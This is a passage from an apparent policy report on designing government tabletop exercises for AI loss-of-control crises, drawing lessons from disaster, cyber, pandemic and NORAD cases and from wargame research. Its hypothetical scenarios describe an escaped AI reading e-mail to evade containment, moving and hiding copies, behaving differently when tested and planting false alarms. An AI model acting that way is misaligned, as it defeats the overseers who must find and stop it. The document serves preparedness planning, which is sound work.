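Running events on a fixed timetable assumes that the players' actions won't change them. This is reasonable for an accident or a flood, but not for an adversarial AI. A fictional hostile AI that kept to its timetable whatever the players did would be less dangerous than a real one, and probably more frustrating to play against.

The staff therefore need a reply to each likely containment move. To prepare one, they can write down whether the model would detect the move and how it could respond. Suppose the model can read the developer's e-mail. If the ministers ask the developer to e-mail a warning to every hosting company, the model reads it and moves its copies before the search begins. If they insist on telephone calls, the search finds two copies. Players who lose a copy because of an e-mail will probably ask what the AI can see before they make their next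 move.

Exercise staff may let the AI counter everything the players do. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. The staff can use this list to limit the AI's responses. A model that exists only on rented servers has no factories or robots, so it can't respond to a power cut by building generators.

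A hazard that can react also changes how the exercise should end, because dormant copies of the AI may become active again after the restrictions are lifted. A good last inject for the cabinet exercise would be a request from the hospitals to reconnect that afternoon, when investigators have searched only half the servers.

Some incidents may also develop faster than people can make decisions. An inject that requires ministers to respond in real time would then be pointless, so the organisers should have ministers decide in advance. For example, they could ask whether the developer's automatic cut-off should be allowed to disconnect eleven hospitals at three in the morning without anyone's approval.

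### A known chain of command

In the cabinet scene, the developer has the technical knowledge, a foreign government has access to the servers, and it is unclear whether the ministers have the legal power to order anything. Authority is also unclear in the United States, where CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the government's AI Action Plan leaves open questions about implementation and authorities. A cabinet that knows its powers may still depend on someone else for its facts, as in the European exercises by Shamir and colleagues, where 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

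Emergency planners normally send each inject to the person who should act on it. Organisers who want to test whether players know who that is should sometimes send it to someone else. For example, the foreign duty officer who offers to cut the power could call the health ministry because he couldn't find any other number. The organisers can also give two players conflicting accounts. Somani and colleagues recommend disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and an inject of this kind could test both. The developer could tell the technology minister that it has found every copy, and an hour later one of its engineers could write to the justice minister to say that it hasn't.

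These injects can easily lead a group to spend half of a two-hour exercise arguing about jurisdiction. That is useful if the exercise is about authority, but if it is about containment, the briefing should state who may order what.

### Disaster, cyber and pandemic exercises

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early study of how the US government could prepare for AI threats, draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. Experts in these fields prepare for threats without knowing exactly what will happen or when. Natural disasters are often easier to prepare for, because planners know fairly well what a flood does and what people need afterwards.

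In July 2004, federal and Louisiana officials met in Baton Rouge to work through a scenario in which a fictional hurricane, Pam, flooded New Orleans. They used it to draft plans for search and rescue, shelter and debris removal. The officials did not have to debate whether people on rooftops needed boats, so they could concentrate on how many boats to send and who would send them. The plans were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later.

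In AI exercises, this kind of practice is most useful for a warning-shot inject in which an essential service stops. If thirty hospitals have to remove faulty dispensing software on the same day, they need pharmacists, paper records and perhaps medicines from elsewhere, much as they would after a storm. Planners can write clear expected actions for this response without knowing why the AI made its error.

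Cyber exercises, including the American and French ones described earlier, add an opponent whose identity is uncertain. They are the best model for a theft inject, because the players have to respond to a human attacker before they know who it is. They are a less reliable guide to an escape. A company that isolates an infected machine can usually rely on its own systems to follow commands, but in an escape it is trying to contain one of those systems.

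In a pandemic exercise, the harm spreads, the data arrive late, and the public has to cooperate. The best-known example is *Event 201*, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. According to the Center's announcement, *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019), current and former leaders in business, government and public health would recommend ways to reduce the economic and social damage from a fictional pandemic. The public could watch online.

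This is the best model for an escape inject in which copies are already spreading. The staff can give ministers a daily count of known copies that is always out of date. If the number doubles every day and hosting companies take three days to report what they find, the real number is eight times the reported one, so ministers who plan for a reported 20 copies are facing 160. A gradual series of injects also fits the view of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once.

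Pandemic planners have also practised explaining unfamiliar measures to a worried public. Between 2015 and 2017, a Johns Hopkins team wrote *The SPARS Pandemic 2025-2028*, a fictional story about the difficulty of communicating about new drugs and vaccines in an emergency. In an AI crisis, the government might have to ask millions of people to install an urgent update from the company whose model has just escaped, and an inject could report that a third of them have refused.

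The comparison with disease is less useful when the AI has aims, because such an AI might hide from testers it knows are coming, and a virus doesn't do that. None of the three traditions helps much with a capability announcement either, because nothing has broken and nobody is hurt. For that inject, organisers are better off copying real company announcements.

### When people take an exercise for the real thing

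On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US congressional watchdog, says that someone had inadvertently fed test scenario data into the live warning computers. Ten fighter aircraft took off. The airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

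Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because software for testing the computers had somehow sent its simulated attack to the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. Built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes, according to an American diplomatic account from the time cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. Even so, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

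NORAD responded by building a separate test facility for $16 million so that staff no longer had to run tests on the live system. It had two more false alarms in June 1980, from a different cause. To check its lines, NORAD continuously sent other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that a faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines in response. NORAD then changed the format so that a line check no longer looked like an attack warning, and added a screen showing its staff what it was sending to the other posts, which they could not see before.

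An AI exercise can't lead to fighters being launched, but its injects are easy to forward. If a minister's assistant photographs a page saying that a dangerous model is running on a named company's servers, and leaves out the heading that marks it as an exercise, the company may face real questions within the hour. Software can also remove the heading. The Eurasia Review article describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend an urgent response. The officer who receives all this sees three reports that agree, but all three are based on the same invented event.

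Exercises can also cause trouble long after they end. Event 201 featured a fictional coronavirus, and about three months later a real one was spreading in China. In its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had to explain that it had not predicted the outbreak and was not forecasting 65 million deaths. The center published a similar statement about SPARS in December 2021 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2021).

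The same thing happened to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. In March 2021, it held an exercise for 19 senior leaders and experts about a fictional outbreak of monkeypox. The fictional start date roughly matched the real outbreak's in 2022, and NTI's report circulated on social media. HKBU Fact Check (2022), a Hong Kong university's fact-checking service, rejected the claim that NTI had predicted the outbreak, and noted that its exercises in 2019 and 2020 had used plague and influenza. An organisation that chooses a different plausible disease each time will probably match a real outbreak eventually.

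AI exercises are even more open to this suspicion because many are set only a year or so ahead and name real countries. AI companies also organise some of them, and could cause the incident they rehearsed. A disclaimer helps only a little. Event 201's organisers had said that their scenario was not a prediction, but people still asked whether it was one.

These rules would deal with most of the problems:

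- Put "EXERCISE – FICTIONAL" on every page, in every file name and at the start of every e-mail subject. Callers should say it at the beginning and end of each telephone call.
- Use a layout that no real agency uses, so that an inject without its label still doesn't look like a genuine alert.
- Send injects only through accounts made for the exercise, and copy the lead controller in on each one. If the exercise needs a real system, limit the permission to named actions and make it expire when play ends, as the Eurasia Review article recommends.
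- Agree on a safety word that stops play at once. Riecker includes this in the briefing for exercise staff, but in an AI exercise the players should know it too, and anyone should be able to use it.
- Choose a second phrase, such as "real event", for news from outside the exercise. A minister who learns of an actual AI incident during play needs a way to say so that nobody will mistake for an inject.
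- Before play, tell any foreign government, company or hosting firm that might hear about the exercise. Write the public statement then as well.
- At the end, have the lead controller announce that play is over and collect the papers.

The Eurasia Review article also suggests deliberately removing a label to see whether anyone stops the report. This is a good test of the safeguards if the report can reach only people who know that a test is under way. Using so many labels does little to reduce realism, because players already know that they are in an exercise and an inject's realism depends mostly on its content, which the labels don't change.

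### The Australian guide's fixed scenario

The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) is a guide to tabletop exercises for Australian businesses and other organisations. In its three scenarios, a chatbot misleads customers, a recruitment tool may be discriminating against applicants, and a grant application written with AI contains false claims and citations. None of the scenarios involves a loss of control.

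Each session lasts an hour and needs only three to five people, including the facilitator. They spend ten minutes on the briefing, ten on a first discussion, thirty on injects and ten on agreeing what to do next. The participants first see the scenario on the day, and the facilitator reveals each inject only when it is due. As in emergency management, the aim is to find gaps in the organisation's systems, not to blame individuals.

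Facilitators may adapt the discussion to their organisation, but the guide tells them to keep the core scenario unchanged and use the injects as written. This makes sense because a facilitator needn't be senior or know anything about AI, and one who changed the chatbot's fault halfway through could easily contradict the rest of the scenario. The rule also lets two branches of a company compare what they found.

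The guide drops the assumption that planners know the right response. It aims to bring out trade-offs and gaps, "not to reach a single correct outcome". The facilitator tests the players' answers by asking for details. If someone says, "We would check the policy," the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where to find it. The same kind of questioning would work just as well with a minister who says the government would use its emergency powers.

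Organisers of a loss-of-control exercise should follow the Australian rule in keeping the core scenario fixed, including the ground truth. But injects can't always stay as written when an AI is reacting to the players, so staff need permission to change or drop any inject that the players have made impossible. The advice to steer discussion away from how the AI works also needs an exception. Ministers need to know whether switching a model off would stop its copies, even if they don't need to understand its design. A facilitator without technical knowledge will therefore need an expert alongside to answer such questions.

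### Useful habits or false confidence

Crisis Response Journal's *Can wargaming help* argues for borrowing from emergency exercises by comparing simulations of digital crises to fire and flood drills. Such simulations would show how people might behave when systems come under stress, though they wouldn't predict the future. A cabinet that has practised once will at least know how to reach the developer at night and who keeps the record of decisions. This knowledge is useful whether the cause is a thief, a programming error or a hostile AI, and it is better learned before an unfamiliar crisis than during one.

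Senators Hart and Goldwater thought checklists would be very useful to NORAD's staff under the enormous pressure of a real attack. But they doubted that checklists could cover every scenario, and asked whether training gave staff the right balance between following a list and using their judgement. In June 1980, the staff recognised false data within minutes, but there was still an air of confusion afterwards. The senators wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that came after a stream of false data. Ministers would face the same problem if an AI planted false alarms before copying itself.

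Participants can also learn the wrong lesson from success. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that defence officials blamed the false alarms on a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape, were reluctant to learn from them, and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. Ministers who contain a fictional AI in two hours may become similarly overconfident in their own government, even though the organisers wrote a scenario in which a cabinet could contain the AI.

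The critics are right about containment, because nobody yet has a proven method to practise. Their case is much weaker for the ordinary work of passing on a warning, finding the person with authority and keeping hospitals open, which an exercise can test fairly well. An after-action report should therefore separate the two, counting the 18 minutes the ministers took to accept the foreign official's offer as a result but not the effect of the power cut.

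## Evidence on how scripting changes what players decide and learn

Suppose four cabinets play the exercise, and all four accept when the foreign official calls, offers to cut the power and gives them a deadline. The ministers might have asked for a power cut without the call, so this result alone would not show that a deadline makes ministers act quickly. Even if the call did prompt them, they may have learned less than they would have from an exercise with no script.

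Researchers have run some good experiments on whether an event changes decisions, though these were about war, not escaped AI models. There is very little evidence on whether scripted exercises teach more than emergent ones or predict real crises better.

### One crisis with different handouts

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four versions of the game, which differed only in two handouts. Teams learned from one handout whether they had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, and from the other whether the neighbour had such a weapon.

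Schneider and colleagues scripted everything else. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed the region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. Every team got the second crisis whatever it had done in the first, and the players knew this. No opponent replied to their moves, and nobody judged whether the moves worked. The researchers designed the game this way to compare teams directly.

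| Who has the cyber weapon | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |
| Both countries | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour | 28% | 0% |
| Neither country | 28% | 0% |

In the game, teams whose only fear was losing control of their nuclear weapons never used them, though some handed launch authority to lower-ranking officers or to automatic systems. Much of the earlier literature had predicted that this fear would tempt a country to strike first. A scriptwriter who shared that view would probably have written the next turn around a panicked first strike.

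The differences in the first crisis are only a few teams per version, so they could easily be chance. The result for nuclear use is harder to attribute to chance. About ten teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If half the teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference to nuclear use, the chance that all ten would have it is roughly 1 in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰).

Although the two handouts described the weapon's chances and uncertainties in nearly identical words, players tended to trust their own weapon and play down the neighbour's. Many teams planned to repair the weakness in their own network, although according to the handout it was unclear how to do so. The researchers could see this because they collected written plans and surveyed each player. After a theft inject, organisers of an AI exercise could similarly ask each minister to write down, before any discussion,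 how likely it is that the rival did it. If the report gives a 60% likelihood and most ministers write 90%, its wording has not conveyed the uncertainty.

Teams also became much more aggressive in the second crisis, and the share that put nuclear forces on alert rose from 33% to 81%. The invasion is the obvious explanation, but the order of the crises may also have contributed, because every team played the milder one first and some players said they had been saving the cyber weapon for later. Separating the two effects would have required some teams to start with the second crisis. The same problem affects any AI exercise in which the second briefing is always worse than the first.

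### A change with no detectable effect

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) presented 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first advised the president on whether an AI system should defend a group of American warships, and whether a human should approve each shot. Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly in 70–85% of tests, and others read 95–99%. The researchers also varied how well the crew had trained with the system.

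Neither change had a detectable effect on what the experts recommended, but such details could still matter. With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the study had less than an even chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 50% in the share of teams choosing an action.

In the second part, the president had used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it had killed sailors from a Chinese maritime militia. Some teams then learned that China was claiming control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan, and others that it had called for calm and that its militia and coast guard vessels had pulled back from the American ships. This did change the teams' responses, but the two versions differed in several facts, including a secret speech by China's leader, so the result doesn't show which fact mattered.

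The fixed script also let Lamparth and colleagues see how much a team's temperament affected its decisions. Of the teams that chose aggressive actions in the first part, 94% chose aggressive actions again in the second, compared with 65% of the teams that had first chosen restrained ones. The researchers admit that their classification is subjective, and it counts even deterrence as aggressive. Because the killings happened in every game, the aggressive teams had not caused a worse crisis for themselves. In an emergent game they might well have done so, and nobody could have told whether their second aggressive decision came from the players or from the situation they had created. This is a strong argument for using scripts in research, whatever their value in training.

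#### AI players as test subjects

The same researchers had three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-4o, play the game. All three reacted to China's behaviour, as the experts had, but GPT-3.5 also reacted to the crew's training. Telling a model that every player was a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to its choices. These models are now old, and newer ones may play such roles better.

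An article in War on the Rocks from September 2026 describes another crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, this time with only AI players. When the players first set their own aims, the two sides avoided war. They avoided it again when one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

If people react the same way, a sentence on a player's role card could matter more than a dramatic inject. The paper acknowledges that a few runs of each version cannot establish the cause. It also notes that running one model a thousand times repeats its biases a thousand times, so organisers would still have to test the idea on people.

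### Four groups that agree

Most organisers run an exercise only a few times. RAND, for example, ran Robot Insurgency four times, and all four groups thought cooperation with China was vital. It is unclear how much anyone can conclude from four groups agreeing.

Suppose four independent groups all make the same choice, and let p be the chance that a similar group would choose differently. The chance that all four make that choice is (1 − p)⁴, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.53. So at the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 53% of similar groups could still choose something else. It would take 11 unanimous groups to bring this limit below 25%, and 29 to bring it below 10%. These figures assume that the groups are a fair sample of the people the organisers care about and that nobody changed the briefing between runs.

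More runs give a narrower estimate of how often players make a choice, but they don't show what caused it. In Intelligence Rising's 43 games, no team delayed a dangerous deployment because of imminent safety concerns. If teams faced that decision in all 43 games and the games were independent, the upper limit on the rate of such delays would be about 7%. But the games all had much the same rules, so they can't show whether players would have waited under different rules.

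To learn what an inject did, organisers need some runs without it. In the second crisis, for example, 82% of the teams with sole access to the cyber weapon used it, but a little over 30% of the teams without the weapon wrote a similar attack into their plans anyway. Giving teams the weapon therefore seems to have added about 50 percentage points to the rate of such attacks.

A small series of exercises can still include a comparison. Suppose an organiser has eight cabinets and draws lots to decide which four receive the foreign official's call. All four of those ask for the power cut within the hour, and none of the others does. If the call made no difference, the draw would produce that split 1 time in 70. Real results are rarely that tidy, and eight groups would be too few to detect a modest effect. But an organiser already planning eight sessions loses little by trying this, except that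 four cabinets don't practise answering the call.

### What studies of learning have measured

Researchers who evaluate training often use the Kirkpatrick model, which separately assesses whether participants like the training, learn from it, behave differently afterwards, and achieve better results in their work. An exercise can do well on the first measure and fail on the rest. For example, ministers may enjoy a loss-of-control exercise and still not know whom to call in a real incident.

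#### Performance during a cyber exercise

*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* examines what predicted success for 23 teams (76 participants) in five exercises on the INJECT platform. Success meant completing a key task (a milestone). The researchers graded each task and the team's e-mails about it by the kind of thinking involved, from remembering a fact to creating something new, and checked whether the two matched. They would not match if, for example, a task required a team to judge whether to inform the national cybersecurity agency and the team sent only "Thanks for the info."

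Each step of mismatch multiplied a team's odds of completing the task by 0.65. A team with a 70% chance of success at a perfect match would have about a 60% chance one step away and 50% two steps away. But the measure explained only about 4% of the variation in success. It also counted a missing e-mail as the largest mismatch, although some tasks, such as blocking an internet address, didn't require one.

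A statistical model that used the text of the e-mails and the platform's activity logs did much better. Given one completed and one missed milestone, it would rate the completed one as more likely about 80% of the time. An instructor could use such a model to notice a struggling team early.

The researchers suggest helping teams think at the right level instead of adding more complex injects. This is reasonable, but the study didn't vary the injects, so it can't show that simpler ones work better. The researchers also didn't test participants' knowledge before and after the exercise, so a team that completed every milestone may have learned a great deal or may have already known the material.

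#### Confidence after a real emergency

Health services have come closer to showing that exercises help in a real emergency. On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena in England, and 116 others needed medical treatment. Two months earlier, the region's health services had held two exercises to practise for an attack with many casualties. In Elsa, a tabletop exercise, 108 staff used a new plan for distributing patients among hospitals. A week later, in Socrates, staff practised the plan in real time, responding to a fictional bombing and shooting at Manchester airport.

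Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers, 79 of whom had responded to the Manchester bombing, and interviewed 21 of them. Staff who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared than those who hadn't. They said the exercises helped them, for example, to follow the plan they had recently practised, adapt it as events developed, and support colleagues who had missed the exercises.

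The study's abstract calls this "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. That overstates the findings, because the study mainly measured what staff thought of their own training, roles and performance. The people at Elsa were also mainly commanders, whose jobs may have made them feel more confident. To show that the exercises improved results, the researchers would have needed a measure such as how long each patient waited for treatment, and a fair comparison between staff or hospitals that had practised and those that had not.

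I still find the specific benefits fairly convincing, because a nurse who says she followed last month's plan is reporting an action, not just a feeling. These benefits support practising a particular plan shortly before someone needs it, but they don't show whether a fixed script was the best way to practise.

#### What the reviews found

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies. Ten of these described a single exercise, and many drew their lessons from participants' feedback or the designers' own reflections. Only two studies reported enough to satisfy every item on the review's quality checklist. One study surveyed participants again after one month and six months, and more organisers should do the same.

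Chambers and colleagues note that other research has found gains in participants' knowledge and confidence, but they call the effect on performance in real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". Their own review couldn't fill that gap because they were looking for design advice and excluded studies that reported only an exercise's outcomes.

Research on other exercises has similar weaknesses. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (2023) concludes that nobody knows whether the usual ways of assessing disaster exercises are effective. Six of the 14 papers in the 2024 review of cyber exercises by Vykopal and colleagues evaluated the exercise itself, and none of the six reported using a specific research method.

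### A direct comparison of scripted and emergent exercises

None of the studies or AI exercises described so far randomly assigned groups to scripted or emergent versions of the same crisis. Such a study may exist, but Schneider and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was very little empirical work on "what makes some games better than others". The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments and funders to support more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear risk. Comparing scripted and emergent crises would be a good use of some of that funding.

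Organisers could run this experiment with the cabinet exercise. Every group would have the same starting conditions, ground truth, first inject and amount of time. After an hour, each group would receive a second briefing. For half of the groups, chosen at random, controllers would base this briefing on the consequences of the ministers' decisions. For the rest, controllers would write it without regard to those decisions.

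A good way to compare scripted and emergent crises is to pair the groups and give each scripted group the exact briefing that the controllers wrote for its emergent partner. Psychologists call this a yoked control. Both halves then see the same set of briefings, and differ only in whether the events follow from the players' own decisions. Giving all the scripted groups one prewritten briefing would be simpler, but if the emergent crises turned out milder, any difference between the halves might come from that instead.

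Some scripted groups will get a briefing that contradicts their decisions. For example, a cabinet that shut the model down may read that it is still running, because the group it was paired with decided to wait. The organisers can tell the scripted groups beforehand that the second part doesn't depend on the first, as Schneider and colleagues did. Players who know this may put less effort into the first hour, but that is one of the effects the study should detect.

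In the last half hour, every group would face the same test, in which the foreign official offers to cut the power. In the emergent version, the controllers would therefore have to leave at least one server running, or find a second copy, before the call comes. The organisers would name the main outcome in advance, and a good one is whether the ministers ask about other copies before they answer. The organisers could also record how long the ministers take to answer and whether anyone asks about evidence. The assessors should watch only this last part of the recording, without knowing which version the group had played.

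The organisers could measure learning by bringing the players back six weeks later for a short exercise about a new crisis, perhaps a stolen model. A questionnaire on the day would mostly show which version the players enjoyed.

If half of the scripted groups ask about other copies and 80% of the emergent groups do, the study needs about 39 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five players per group, that is 390 people, which is fewer than Schneider and colleagues recruited over two years but far more than the ministers who will ever be available. A university could start with students on the INJECT platform, which Vykopal and colleagues say supports fixed and branching scenarios and up to 100 teams at once. But branches written in advance would test conditional events, so a study of emergent events would still need controllers. A result from students would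 also be only a first indication of how a cabinet would behave.

The same study could also begin to test which version of the exercise better helps players predict real incidents. At the end, each group would list three problems it expects in the next real AI incident. A year later, assessors would compare the lists with published incident reports and count the matches for each version. There are now enough reported incidents to make this possible, but most are mild, so a version that helps players predict them may still be a poor guide to a crisis in which nobody can stop the AI.
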